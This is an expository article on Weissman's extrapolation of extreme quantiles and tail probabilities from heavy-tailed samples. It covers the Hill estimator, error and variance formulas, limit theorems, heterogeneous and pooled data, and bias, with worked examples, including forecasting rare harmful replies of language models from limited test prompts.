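# Weissman extrapolation of extreme quantiles and tail probabilities

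## From a sample to a quantile beyond it

The Weissman estimator is a formula from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values of a random quantity. It uses a sample of measurements to estimate a level so high that probably none of them reached it. It can also be inverted to estimate the probability of exceeding a level that nobody has yet observed. Ishay Weissman published it in 1978, in a paper on estimating large quantiles from the k largest observations of a sample. It is usually used in insurance, finance and the environmental sciences, where rare large losses or high water levels matter more than average ones.

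Testing language models presents the same difficulty. Suppose a developer runs 5,000 prompts through a model, scores each reply for how close it comes to something harmful, and wants to know the score that one prompt in a billion will exceed. If the prompts are a random draw, the chance that the 5,000 include at least one such prompt is about one in 200,000. These proportions are realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the daily load of deployed models at billions.

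De Haan's (2012) lecture slides, *Natural Disasters*, start from the 1953 storm that broke many of the sea walls in the Netherlands and killed about 2,000 people. The government then decided that the dikes should be high enough to limit the probability of a flood to 1 in 10,000 in any given year, but the engineers had only 100 years of observations. De Haan plots the recorded water levels, which stop far short of the target, and asks how to extend the graph.

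### Where the data run out

Let X be the quantity of interest and n the number of measurements of it. The survival function S(x) is the probability that X exceeds x. The quantile q(p) is the level that X exceeds with probability p, so a single measurement has a one in a hundred chance of exceeding q(0.01). In finance, q(p) is called Value at Risk, and in the environmental sciences it is called a return level. It is an extreme quantile when p is so small that the sample probably contains no values above q(p).

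The order statistics are the sample sorted by size, here from the largest observation, X₍₁₎, to the smallest, X₍ₙ₎. Without any theory, one can estimate S(x) by the share of observations above x. This empirical survival function falls in steps of 1/n and reaches zero at the largest observation. It is useless beyond that point because it estimates the chance of exceeding any higher level as zero, and q(p) as X₍₁₎ for every p below 1/n. A sample of 5,000 therefore gives the same quantile estimate for a probability of one in ten thousand as for one in a billion.

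That answer is almost certainly too low. The maximum falls below q(p) only if all n draws do, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or very nearly exp(−np). *A refined Weissman estimator for extreme quantiles* (Allouche, El Methni and Girard, 2022) uses this calculation to show why extrapolation is unavoidable once np is close to zero. For the Dutch dikes, np is 100/10,000 = 0.01, so a century of records had about a 99% chance of containing no year as bad as the one the dikes had to withstand. For 5,000 prompts and a one-in-a-billion case, the chance of seeing no such case is 99.9995%.

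Counting the observations more carefully won't help estimate a quantile beyond the sample. A region without data contains no information, and any guarantee about it needs an additional assumption (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*). Weissman's method needs an assumption about the shape of the tail, the part of the distribution that covers the large values.

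### Heavy tails

The simplest distribution with the right shape is the Pareto law, for which

S(x) = (x/c)^(−1/γ) for all x ≥ c.

Here c is the smallest possible value and γ, a positive number, is the tail index. With γ = 0.5, doubling the level divides the probability of exceeding it by four. With γ = 1, doubling the level only halves the probability, so a larger γ means a heavier tail, where very large values are less rare. Extrapolation depends on this factor being the same at every level for a given γ, so that going from 10 to 20 divides the probability by as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

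Solving the Pareto law for the level gives q(p) = c·p^(−γ). If one divides the quantile for a small probability p by the quantile for a larger probability r, the constant c drops out:

q(p)/q(r) = (r/p)^γ.

So anyone who knows one quantile and the tail index knows all the others.

Hardly any real quantity follows a Pareto law from its smallest value upwards, and the theory does not need it to. The requirement is only that the tail behave more and more like one at higher levels. To write this down it helps to have one more function, U(t), the level that X exceeds with probability 1/t. U(100) is the one-in-a-hundred level and U(1,000,000) the one-in-a-million level. A distribution has a heavy tail, with tail index γ, if for every y > 0

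U(ty)/U(t) → y^γ as t grows.

Far enough into the tail, making an event y times rarer multiplies its level by y^γ, whatever the starting level. *Semi-Parametric Probability-Weighted Moments Estimation Revisited* (Caeiro, Gomes and Vandewalle, 2012) gives both this statement and the equivalent one for probabilities, S(tx)/S(t) → x^(−1/γ). Both versions allow a slowly changing factor, such as a logarithm, to multiply the power function. The definition is standard, and recent work such as *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) still starts from it.

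Many textbook distributions are heavy-tailed in this sense. For example, Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has tail index γ = 1/ν, so γ is 0.25 for four degrees of freedom. A heavy-tailed quantity has a finite mean only if γ is below 1, and a finite variance only if γ is below 1/2.

The tail index here is always γ. Economists often use the name "tail index" for α = 1/γ instead, as Danielsson and de Vries (1997) do in *Beyond the Sample*. A larger α means a thinner tail.

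### The Hill estimator

The tail index has to come from the data, and only the largest observations have much to tell about it. Choose a number k, small compared with n, and take the (k+1)-th largest observation as the threshold u. Exactly k observations then lie above u, barring ties. The Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill proposed in 1975, is

γ̂ = (1/k) · [log(X₍₁₎/u) + log(X₍₂₎/u) + … + log(X₍ₖ₎/u)].

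That is, divide each of the k largest observations by the threshold, take natural logarithms, and average.

If the tail above u is exactly Pareto, the log-ratios log(X/u) for observations above u follow an exponential distribution with mean γ, so their average estimates γ. The distribution is exponential because, given that X exceeds u, the probability that log(X/u) exceeds a number s is P(X > u·e^s) / P(X > u), which equals e^(−s/γ) under the Pareto law.

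Hill derived his estimator of the tail index by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values under which the observed data are most probable. He assumed that the power law holds exactly above a known threshold and made no assumption about the distribution below it. Weissman started from the joint distribution that the k largest observations approach as the sample grows. The lecture notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* compare the two derivations, which lead to almost the same formula for estimating the tail index, whereby Hill divides by the threshold fixed in advance, whereas Weissman divides by the smallest of the k observations. The notes use both names for the estimator.

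Because the method uses ratios, changing the unit of measurement makes no difference. Moving the zero point does, as the online tutorial *Semiparametric methods and Hill estimation* points out. With a threshold of 2, an observation of 4 has a log-ratio of log 2, or 0.69. Adding 10 to every value in the sample reduces this to log(14/12), or 0.15. The shift does not change the distribution's limiting tail index, but it can greatly change the estimate from a finite sample. The problem hardly comes up for rainfall or insurance claims, which have a natural zero. For a score on an arbitrary scale, somebody has to choose the zero, and the forecast depends on that choice. Some estimators, such as Pickands's from 1975, avoid this by working with differences between observations.

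### From the threshold to the extreme quantile

Weissman's formula now takes three lines. The target is q(p), which in the other notation is U(1/p). The starting point is U(n/k), the level that X exceeds with probability k/n. This one lies inside the sample, and the threshold u is the natural estimate of it, because k of the n observations are larger. Put t = n/k in the definition of a heavy tail, and choose y so that ty = 1/p. Then y = k/(np), and

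U(1/p)/U(n/k) ≈ (k/(np))^γ.

The quantity in the bracket is the extrapolation ratio, d = k/(np). It is the fraction of the sample above the threshold divided by the target probability, so it measures how many times rarer the target event is than the rarest thing the fit starts from. Replacing U(n/k) by u and γ by its estimate gives the Weissman estimator:

q̂(p) = u · d^γ̂.

The assumption enters at the approximation sign in the middle line. Danielsson and de Vries reach the same formula from a fuller description of the tail, a power law times a correction that fades at high levels. In their derivation, the ratio of two quantiles is the power of d times a factor made up of the corrections at the target level and at the threshold. They set that factor to one, which introduces no error if the tail is exactly Pareto above u but is otherwise a source of bias.

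For the reverse question, fix a level x above the threshold and solve x = u · d^γ̂ for the probability hidden in d. The result is the tail-probability estimator:

p̂(x) = (k/n) · (x/u)^(−1/γ̂).

The estimate p̂(x) is the share of the sample above the threshold times the fitted probability that an observation above the threshold reaches x. It also follows from Hill's likelihood, which has two parameters, the exponent of the power law and the constant in front. Substituting their maximum likelihood estimates into the power law gives the same p̂(x) as the estimate of S(x). Weissman's quantile formula is the inverse of this fitted tail.

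### A small case, both ways

Suppose we want to use a sample of n = 1,000 measurements to estimate the level that one draw in 100,000 exceeds. We use the k = 50 largest values, and the threshold is the 51st largest, u = 2. The Hill estimate, which is the average log-ratio of those 50 values to the threshold, is γ̂ = 0.4, so they are typically about e^0.4, or 1.5, times the threshold.

Here p = 0.00001, so np = 0.01 and d = 50/0.01 = 5,000. Raising 5,000 to the power 0.4 gives 30.2, and twice that is about 60. We estimate that one draw in 100,000 will exceed 60.

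Reversing the calculation gives the estimated probability of exceeding a given level. A level of 60 is 30 times the threshold, and 1/γ̂ is 2.5. Thirty to the power 2.5 is about 4,930, and 0.05 divided by 4,930 is about 0.0000101. This matches the original one in 100,000, apart from the rounding of 60.3 to 60. A level of 100 is 50 times the threshold, so the estimated chance of exceeding it is about 0.0000028, or one in 350,000.

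The same fit gives a level for any probability at all:

| Chance of exceeding the level | Extrapolation ratio d | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 | 2 (the threshold) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 9.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 24 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 60 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 50,000,000 | 2,400 |

The second row is roughly where the largest of the 1,000 measurements should fall. Every row below it is extrapolation, and the estimate of 60 is already about six times larger than anything the sample is likely to contain. The calculation produces no warning as d increases, even though an error in γ̂ then distorts the estimate more.

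Software does not always use this formula. The tutorial's version has (k+1)/(n+1) instead of k/n, which changes the estimate in the small case from 60.3 to 60.8. This difference is negligible compared with the uncertainty in γ̂, but it can explain why two programs disagree in the third digit.

### One straight line

All of this fits into one picture. Plot the level x on the horizontal axis and the probability of exceeding it on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. Taking logarithms of the tail-probability estimator gives

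log p̂(x) = log(k/n) − (1/γ̂) · (log x − log u),

which is a straight line. It passes through the point for the threshold, here a level of 2 and a probability of 0.05, and its slope is −1/γ̂, here −2.5. To estimate a quantile, start from the probability on the vertical axis, go across to the line and read off the level below. To estimate a probability, start from the level and go up. Every tenfold drop in probability moves the level by the same distance to the right, a factor of 10^0.4, or 2.5.

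One could draw much the same line by eye through the last points of the plot, or fit it by least squares. Aban and Meerschaert (2004) start from that idea in *Generalized least-squares estimators for the thickness of heavy tails*. The points are poorly suited to ordinary least squares because they come from sorted data, which makes neighbouring points correlated. By accounting for the means and covariances of the largest order statistics, Aban and Meerschaert get better estimates of the slope. They also find a connection with Hill's estimator that they call surprising. Unlike a regression line, Weissman's line has to go through the threshold point, so only its slope is free.

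Because there is only one line, an error in the quantile and an error in the probability are the same gap measured along different axes. Danielsson and de Vries show this with a pair of limit theorems. The two errors can still differ in size. Suppose the true tail in the small case also has slope −2.5 but lies 10% further to the right. Then the estimated levels are all about 9% too low, while the true probability of exceeding any given level is 1.1^2.5, or 1.27, times the estimate. When the tail index is below one, errors are proportionally larger in the probability than in the quantile.

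### What has to be true of the data

The derivation leans on three assumptions, and they are not equally easy to defend.

The draws should be independent. Five thousand prompts made by rewording fifty templates are not really 5,000 draws, because a high score on one wording will tend to come with high scores on other wordings of the same template. Some dependence is tolerable. Caeiro and colleagues allow for weakly dependent observations, and Danielsson and de Vries cite proofs that the Hill estimator still converges to the right value for several standard time series models, including some in which volatile periods cluster as in financial returns. But convergence as the sample grows does not guarantee accuracy at a fixed sample size, where dependence generally means that k observations carry less information than k independent ones would.

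All draws should also come from the distribution the forecast is about, because even a perfect fit to the tail does not correct for sampling from the wrong distribution. For language models, this means the test prompts should resemble those of real users. Jones and colleagues assume this for their forecasts. They note that data from a beta test can partly narrow the gap between test prompts and real ones, though not where usage changes over time.

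The power law itself is the hardest of the three to check, because a heavy tail is defined by a limit that no sample reaches. Hall and Weissman (1997), in *On the estimation of extreme tail probabilities*, describe the usual situation, in which the approximation should improve further into the tail but nobody knows how good it is at the levels in question. This is also why k should be a small fraction of n. A large k steadies the average in the Hill formula but brings in observations from the body of the distribution, where the power law need not hold.

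The tails of some distributions never approach a power law. In extreme value theory, tails are classified by a number that is also written as γ but can be zero or negative. As Engelke and colleagues explain, it is positive for heavy tails, zero for light tails such as those of the normal and exponential distributions, and negative for distributions with a finite upper limit. Weissman's formula covers only positive values, and the Hill estimator can't reveal that a sample falls outside that case, because it averages logarithms of numbers larger than one and so is always positive. In the tutorial's example of wind speeds recorded at Lyon, the Hill estimates are unusually stable at around 0.1, which would normally be reassuring. But maximum likelihood estimates, which can take either sign, are much closer to zero, and for other wind series they are negative.

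De Haan's slides derive a more general formula that works whether γ is positive, zero or negative. It requires estimating a scale as well as γ. When γ is positive, the scale is approximately γ times the threshold, and substituting this value gives Weissman's formula. When γ is negative, the estimated quantiles approach a finite upper limit as p shrinks.

The ceiling matters for language models because a natural quantity to measure is the elicitation probability, the probability that one fixed prompt makes the model produce the behaviour in question. No probability exceeds 1, so the distribution of elicitation probabilities cannot have a power-law tail. Weissman's formula does not account for this limit. If every number in the small case is divided by ten, the threshold becomes an elicitation probability of 0.2, and the tail index stays at 0.4 because the ratios have not changed. The estimate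 for one prompt in 100,000 is then an elicitation probability of 6. Using the formula requires first transforming the probabilities to a scale without an upper limit, as Jones and colleagues do with an elicitation score that grows without bound as the probability approaches 1. The tail on the new scale may still be light, and the formula applies only if it is heavy.

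## How an error in the tail index grows with extrapolation

In the example above, the 50 largest of 1,000 measurements gave an estimated tail index γ of 0.4, but those data would also be quite compatible with a true value of 0.5. In that case, the level exceeded by one draw in 1,000 would be 14 instead of 9.6, and the level exceeded by one in 100,000 would be 141 instead of 60. The same error in γ therefore makes the estimate too low by a factor of 1.5 at the nearer level and 2.3 at the further one.

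### Three sources of error

Taking logarithms turns the power in Weissman's formula into a product:

log q̂(p) = log u + γ̂ · log d.

The true quantile has a similar form, with the true tail index in place of the estimate and U(n/k), the level that the threshold estimates, in place of u:

log q(p) = log U(n/k) + γ · log d + δ.

The last term, δ, is whatever the power law misses between U(n/k) and the target. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

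log q̂(p) − log q(p) = (γ̂ − γ) · log d + [log u − log U(n/k)] − δ.

This identity is exact. An error on the log scale corresponds to a ratio on the original scale, so a log error of 0.1 means an error of about 10%, and a log error of 0.7 means an error of about a factor of two.

Only the error from the tail index grows with the distance extrapolated. In the small case, log d is 8.5 for one draw in 100,000, so an error of 0.1 in γ becomes an error of 0.85 in the log of the estimate, or a factor of 2.3. This log error grows slowly because it is proportional to log d. Each further tenfold drop in the target probability multiplies the factor by 10^0.1, or 1.26. The error from the threshold does not depend on d, because it only shifts the whole fitted line sideways.

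The size of δ depends on how quickly the tail settles into a power law. The usual description is the second-order condition, which for large t amounts to

U(ty)/U(t) ≈ y^γ · [1 + A(t) · (y^ρ − 1)/ρ].

Here A(t) shrinks to zero roughly like t^ρ, where ρ, the second-order parameter, is negative. Setting t = n/k and y = d shows that δ is about A(n/k) · (d^ρ − 1)/ρ. As d grows, d^ρ goes to zero and δ levels off at A(n/k)/|ρ|. The tail's curvature beyond the threshold therefore adds only a limited error, provided the condition still holds that far out. But the same curvature also biases γ̂ through the k observations used to estimate it, and log d multiplies that bias.

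### The variance of the estimated quantile

Suppose for now that the tail is exactly Pareto above the threshold, so δ is zero and only chance errors remain. The Hill estimator is then an average of k log-ratios from an exponential distribution with mean γ. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so each log-ratio has variance γ² and their average has variance γ²/k. The lecture notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* get the same value by integration. With k = 50 and γ = 0.4, the standard error of the tail index is 0.057.

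The threshold u varies because the number of observations above the fixed level U(n/k) varies between samples. This number varies around k with a standard deviation of about √k, or 1/√k relative to k. The true probability of exceeding u differs from k/n by about the same relative amount. Along a power law, a small relative change in probability corresponds to a relative change in level γ times as large. So log u has a standard deviation of about γ/√k and a variance of about γ²/k, the same as the Hill estimator's.

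The two errors are independent. Wherever the threshold happens to fall, the ratios of the larger observations to it behave like fresh draws from a Pareto law that starts at 1, so they carry no trace of the threshold's own error. This independence also holds in the limit for tails that are only approximately Pareto, as Bobbia, Dombry and Varron showed in *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019). The variances therefore add:

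Var(log q̂(p)) ≈ γ² · (1 + (log d)²)/k.

The 1 in the bracket comes from the threshold, and the (log d)² comes from the tail index. The Toulouse working paper *Extreme value inference for heterogeneous heavy-tailed data* (Daouia, Hachem and Stupfler, 2026) has the same expression in its limit theorem for the Weissman estimator. Most statements of that theorem leave out the 1 because (log d)² soon becomes much larger as d grows. At d = 5,000, the threshold accounts for just over 1% of the variance.

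In the small case, the estimate of 60 has a standard deviation of 0.49 on the log scale. Dividing and multiplying the estimate by exp(1.96 × 0.49), or 2.6, gives an approximate 95% interval from 23 to 156. The interval covers only chance error, not any bias from curvature.

### Why the probability is less certain

The tail-probability estimator uses the same γ̂ and u. Let p now be the true probability of exceeding a fixed level x, and d = k/(np) as before. For small errors,

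log p̂(x) − log p ≈ (1/γ) · {(γ̂ − γ) · log d + [log u − log U(n/k)]}.

The expression in braces is the chance error of the log quantile. Dividing by γ removes the γ² from the variance:

Var(log p̂(x)) ≈ (1 + (log d)²)/k.

To see why γ has to disappear, suppose we square every observation in a Pareto sample and also square the level x. The tail index, its Hill estimate and the log distance from the threshold to the level all double, so p̂(x) does not change. Raising a Pareto sample to a suitable power can produce a Pareto sample with any other tail index, so the accuracy of the estimated probability cannot depend on the index. Danielsson and de Vries have a γ in their limit theorem for the probability only because they measure the extrapolation by log(x/u), which is about γ · log d, and the two factors of γ cancel.

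So the standard deviation of the log probability is 1/γ times that of the log quantile, or 2.5 times at γ = 0.4. The table gives the factor by which a 95% interval extends in each direction in the small case, with k = 50 and a true γ of 0.4.

| True chance of exceeding the level | d | Factor for the level | Factor for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
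| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 2.6 | 11 |

The third column applies to estimating a quantile, such as the height needed for a new dike. The fourth applies to estimating a probability, such as how often an existing dike will fail or how often a model's replies will exceed a fixed harm score. The probability is the less certain of the two when γ is below 1 and the more certain when γ is above 1.

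The last column also leaves out an asymmetry in the probability errors. The log quantile is a linear function of γ̂, but the log probability depends on 1/γ̂, so at long distances the errors that understate the risk are larger than those that overstate it. At d = 5,000, a Hill estimate two standard errors too high makes the estimated probability 6.5 times too large, while an estimate two standard errors too low makes it 29 times too small.

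### The limit theorem

The standard theorem on the Weissman estimator is Theorem 4.3.8 in de Haan and Ferreira's 2006 textbook, which Allouche and colleagues restate in a slightly more general form. It concerns a sequence of ever larger samples, in which k and p may change with n. For the Hill estimator, it assumes the second-order condition with a negative ρ, and four things about the sequence:

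- k → ∞ and k/n → 0. The fit uses more and more observations, but they come from an ever smaller top fraction of the sample.
- √k · A(n/k) → λ, for some finite number λ. The bias of the Hill estimator shrinks at least as fast as its standard error, so that neither swamps the other.
- d → ∞. The target moves further and further beyond the threshold, which is why the threshold's own error drops out of the result.
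- log d/√k → 0. The extrapolation does not outrun the precision of the tail index.

Then

(√k/log d) · (q̂(p)/q(p) − 1) → a normal distribution with mean λ/(1 − ρ) and variance γ².

The relative error of the quantile behaves like the error of the Hill estimator multiplied by log d. Other estimators of γ can replace Hill's if they have a normal limit, and the quantile's relative error, divided by log d, then has a limit with the same mean and variance. Hill's has the smallest variance of the estimators that Allouche and colleagues consider. The Zipf estimator, a least-squares slope fitted to a plot of the sample quantiles, has twice that variance.

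The last condition matters most for extrapolation. The error in γ̂ is of order 1/√k, and the formula multiplies it by log d. If the product log d/√k goes to zero, the estimated quantile converges to the true one in relative terms. If it does not, more data never make the estimate reliable. Bobbia and colleagues separate these two questions. They prove a normal limit for the logarithm of q̂(p)/q(p) that holds however fast p shrinks, as long as the bias is negligible. From it they get the interval

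q̂(p) · exp(±1.96 · γ̂ · log d/√k),

which contains the true quantile 95% of the time in the limit. Without the fourth condition the interval still has the right coverage, but it need not narrow. If log d grows as fast as √k, for example, and γ is 0.4, the interval always extends by a factor of about 2.2 each way. Bobbia and colleagues conclude that the estimator is consistent if and only if log(np)/√k → 0, which is the same condition, since log d and log(np) differ in size by at most log k, and that is negligible beside √k. They describe it as a limit for extrapolation.

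The log scale also matters in practice. A symmetric interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is just as good in theory because the two intervals agree once the errors are small, but the errors in the small case are too large for that. The symmetric interval would run from 3 to 118, with its lower end well below 9.6, the level that the largest of 1,000 observations should reach.

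### What the condition does not exclude

How fast may p shrink? Let k = n^b for some b between 0 and 1, and let p = n^(−a). Then

log d = (a + b − 1) · log n, while √k = n^(b/2).

Any positive power of n eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, so log d/√k goes to zero for every a. The theorem therefore covers both p = 1/n² and p = 1/n¹⁰. It would fail only for probabilities that shrink much faster, such as p = exp(−√k).

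The theorem does not bound the error in any particular sample, even though it permits almost unlimited extrapolation as the sample grows. With k = n^(2/3), both p = 1/n² and p = 1/n¹⁰ satisfy its conditions. For p = 1/n², the ratio log d/√k is 0.035 with a billion observations, 0.23 with a million and 0.83 with 5,000. For p = 1/n¹⁰ and 5,000 observations, the target event has a probability of one in 10³⁷ and the ratio is 4.8. Even with an exact power law and γ = 0.4, the 95% interval for the level would then extend by a factor of more than 40 in each direction.

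A condition on how p changes with n cannot exclude any forecast from a single data set, because the same n and p can belong to many different sequences. With n fixed at 5,000, every probability below one is n^(−a) for some a, and one in a billion is n^(−2.43). The condition on bias has the same problem, since any value of √k · A(n/k) at n = 5,000 is compatible with every limit λ. For a given sample, we can instead check the size of log d/√k, which the variance formulas already contain.

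Bobbia and colleagues come closer to a guarantee for finite samples. They couple each observation above the threshold to a draw from an exact Pareto law generated from the same random number, then measure how far apart the two are. This bounds the distance between the actual distribution of √k(γ̂ − γ) and its normal limit, where distance is roughly how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The bound has two parts. The first is about 6.4γ/√k, which is 0.9 times the limiting standard deviation at k = 50 and still 0.37 times at k = 292, the value of n^(2/3) for 5,000 observations. The second is √k times the typical gap, on the log scale, between the true tail beyond the threshold and a Pareto tail, which can't be calculated without knowing the true tail.

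### Judging the accuracy from the data

Hall and Weissman tried to estimate the accuracy instead of assuming it. They measured it by the mean squared difference between the fitted and the true probability of exceeding a level x, for a sample of size n and a given choice of k. This difference is unknown if x lies beyond the data, because the true probability is unknown there. They therefore replaced n with a smaller sample size m, and x with a lower level y within the range of the data. The share of the full sample above y can stand in for the true probability of exceeding y. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed one, then shows how far the fitted probabilities typically are from that share.

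Suppose ten of 5,000 observations exceed y. One could draw many samples of 100 from the 5,000, fit the tail in each, and extrapolate to y. About four in five of these samples contain no value above y, so the fit has to extrapolate beyond the data, and each estimate can be compared with the full-sample proportion of 10 in 5,000. Repeating this for different values of k shows which works best.

The smaller resamples also avoid a problem that Danielsson and de Vries point out. A full-size bootstrap estimates the Hill estimator's bias as zero, because the resampled estimates average out to the original one.

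Hall and Weissman's method is weakest where it infers the error at n and x from the error measured at m and y. For this step they assume that the departure from the power law fades in a regular way, which is a milder assumption than an exact Pareto tail. The method can reveal a fit that extrapolates badly within the sample, but it can't detect a tail whose behaviour changes just beyond the largest observation.

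### Observations that do not share one distribution

The results so far assume that every observation comes from the same distribution. A test set for a language model often violates this assumption, for example when a developer takes a fixed number of prompts from each of a dozen categories. Daouia and colleagues extend the theory to this case. They require the observations to be independent but allow each to have its own distribution, as long as the average of the n survival functions approaches a heavy tail at high levels. The Hill and Weissman estimators still have normal limits, under weaker conditions than earlier work needed.

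Mixing distributions can reduce the variance but does not increase it. Let pᵢ be the probability that observation i exceeds a fixed threshold. The number of observations above the threshold has variance Σpᵢ − Σpᵢ². If every pᵢ is tiny, the second sum is negligible and the usual formulas hold. Observations that are almost certain to exceed the threshold add little variance to the count. Daouia and colleagues write R for the limit of Σpᵢ²/Σpᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, and the variance of the Hill estimator becomes γ²(1 − R)/k. For targets far beyond the threshold, the variance of the Weissman estimator shrinks by the same factor.

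Mixing distributions biases the tail index estimate, and the direction of the bias depends on which distribution is the contaminant. In one model, a few observations from a heavier-tailed distribution contaminate the sample. Suppose k is 100, the tail index of interest is 0.4, and five of the observations above the threshold come from a distribution with index 0.8. These five have log-ratios that average 0.8 instead of 0.4, which raises the Hill estimate by 0.02, or half a standard error. At d = 5,000, the estimated quantile is then about 20% too high.

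The opposite case, where a lasting share of the observations comes from the heaviest tail and the rest from lighter ones, is more worrying for a forecast of rare harm. Far enough out, the heaviest tail alone determines the extreme quantiles, but lighter-tailed observations still sit above the threshold and pull the Hill estimate down. If 20 of the 100 observations above the threshold have an index of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the estimated quantile at d = 5,000 is about a quarter too low. In simulations with samples of 1,000 from Pareto and Fréchet distributions, Daouia and colleagues found that the Hill estimator did worse as the share of the heaviest component fell.

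The worst case is a tail index that varies smoothly with a recorded characteristic that the analyst ignores. The Hill estimator then converges to the largest index in the population, but slowly. To first order, it falls short by a fraction 1/log n, which is 12% for 5,000 observations and still 7% for a million. Daouia and colleagues' theorem for the extreme quantile does not cover this case, because it requires ρ to be negative and here ρ is zero.

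They apply the theory to 9,001 data breaches reported in the United States between 2005 and 2019, measured by the number of records affected. With k = 1,700, the tail index is 2.02. They estimate R at 0.48, which narrows the 95% interval for the level exceeded by one breach in 9,001 from 17–70 billion records to 20–57 billion. They justify their variance estimate with a heuristic argument and do not prove that the estimate converges.

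The point estimate of 34 billion records is probably too high. This is a bigger problem than the width of the interval, and narrowing the interval would not fix it. The largest breach in the data affected 3 billion records. If the fitted tail were right, the chance that none of 9,001 breaches exceeded 3 billion would be only about 4%.

### Pooling several samples

One can fit groups of observations with different tails separately, but each fit then has a smaller k. Pooling recovers some of the lost precision where the groups turn out to be alike. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler, 2021) combines the separate Hill estimates in a weighted average. For independent samples with the same tail index, the variance is smallest when the weights are proportional to each sample's k, and the pooled estimate is then asymptotically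 as precise as a Hill estimate from all the data together. For example, pooling four such samples with equal k gives half the standard error of one sample.

If the groups have the same tail index but different scales, each group can keep its own threshold and use the pooled index. If their extreme quantiles are also the same, the quantile estimates can be averaged too. This should be a geometric average, taken on the logarithms, because the log quantile is linear in γ̂. In the simulations of Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler, ordinary averages had much larger bias and variance. They also build their confidence intervals on the log scale, which tends to make the intervals more accurate. The limit theorem still holds with the total k in place of the single one, again on the condition that log d/√k goes to zero.

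Pooling is only safe if the tail indices are equal, which can be tested. For independent samples, the test adds up the squared differences between each Hill estimate and the pooled one, each divided by its estimated variance, and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution. The test needs a lot of data to be useful. Suppose two independent samples with k = 50 each give estimates of 0.4 and 0.6. The test statistic is 3.85 and the 5% critical value is 3.84, so the test only just rejects equality. Yet if both samples have the same threshold, the quantile at d = 5,000 is five and a half times higher with an index of 0.6 than with an index of 0.4. Two groups can easily pass the test and still have quantiles at d = 5,000 that differ by a factor of three or four.

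## Bias, the choice of k and the limits of extrapolation

A larger k reduces the chance error of an extrapolated quantile but increases its bias, and the bias does not average out over repeated samples.

### Two biases that partly cancel

The function A(t) from the second-order condition measures how far the tail is from a power law at the level exceeded by one draw in t on average. In most textbook cases A(t) is approximately c·t^ρ for some constant c, so at the threshold, where t = n/k, it is approximately c·(k/n)^|ρ|. Halving k therefore halves the departure from the power law if ρ is −1, but reduces it by only 16% if ρ is −0.25, in which case k has to fall by a factor of 16 to halve it.

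Allouche and colleagues list ρ as −1 for the Fréchet distribution, −γ for the generalised Pareto and −2γ for Student's t. In the last two families, thinner tails therefore approach a power law more slowly. Student's t has ρ = −0.5 with four degrees of freedom and −0.2 with ten. Moving the zero point can also change ρ. According to *Optimal Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and High Quantiles* (Ferreira and de Vries, 2004), adding a constant to a Fréchet variable with γ below 1 changes ρ from −1 to −γ. With γ = 0.4, the shifted variable's tail therefore approaches a power law much more slowly.

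The Hill estimator's bias is about A(n/k)/(1 − ρ). Putting this into the error identity for the log quantile, together with the curvature term δ, gives

log bias ≈ A(n/k) · [log d/(1 − ρ) − (d^ρ − 1)/ρ].

Caeiro and colleagues' expansion of the quantile error gives the same formula. The first term in the bracket is the Hill estimator's bias times log d. The second is the tail's departure from a power law between the threshold and the target. Both are positive and one is subtracted from the other, so they partly cancel.

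If A is positive, levels just above the threshold rise faster than the index γ implies. The Hill estimator therefore overestimates γ, and Weissman's formula extrapolates at this faster rate all the way to the target. The true tail also rises faster at first, which cancels some of the error, but its rate soon settles down to γ. The two terms are equal at d = 4.9 when ρ = −1, and somewhere between 2.7 and 7.4 for any other ρ. The estimate of a quantile about five times rarer than the threshold can therefore be nearly unbiased even when the estimate of the tail index is biased. Much further out, the second term levels off at 1/|ρ| while the first keeps growing.

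### A tail with a known answer

If P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x²) for positive x, the level exceeded with probability 1/t is U(t) = √(t − 1). Expanding this for large t gives γ = 0.5, ρ = −1 and A(t) = 1/(2t). The sample size in this example is n = 5,000, and the true quantile at the target probability of one in a billion is 31,623.

Replacing the threshold and the Hill estimate with their population values isolates the bias. The threshold becomes u = U(n/k), and the Hill estimate becomes the mean of log(X/u) over all X above u, which is (t/2) · log(t/(t − 1)) with t = n/k. For k = 1,000, t is 5, the threshold is 2 and the Hill value is 2.5 · log 1.25, or 0.558. The extrapolation ratio is 200 million, so the estimate is 2 · (200,000,000)^0.558, or about 85,500. This is 2.7 times the true value, although the Hill value exceeds the true tail index by only 0.058.

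The table also gives the 95% factors for chance error, from the variance formulas for an exact power law.

| k | Hill value | Level too high by a factor of | Probability too high by a factor of | Chance factor, level | Chance factor, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.505 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 5.2 | 27 |
| 360 | 0.519 | 1.36 | 1.80 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.558 | 2.70 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

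The probability column is the level column raised to the power 1/γ̂.

At k = 100 the bias is negligible compared with the chance error. At k = 1,000 the interval, which accounts only for chance error, is narrower and extends by a factor of 1.8 each way. But the estimate is typically 2.7 times too high, so the interval will usually miss the true value.

At this extrapolation distance, the bias of the Hill estimator and the curvature of the tail barely offset each other. For k = 1,000, the bias adds 1.11 to the log error and the curvature subtracts 0.11. The second-order approximation also understates the error, giving a factor of 2.35 instead of the exact 2.70, because a threshold exceeded by a fifth of the sample is too low for the approximation to be accurate.

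### Choosing k

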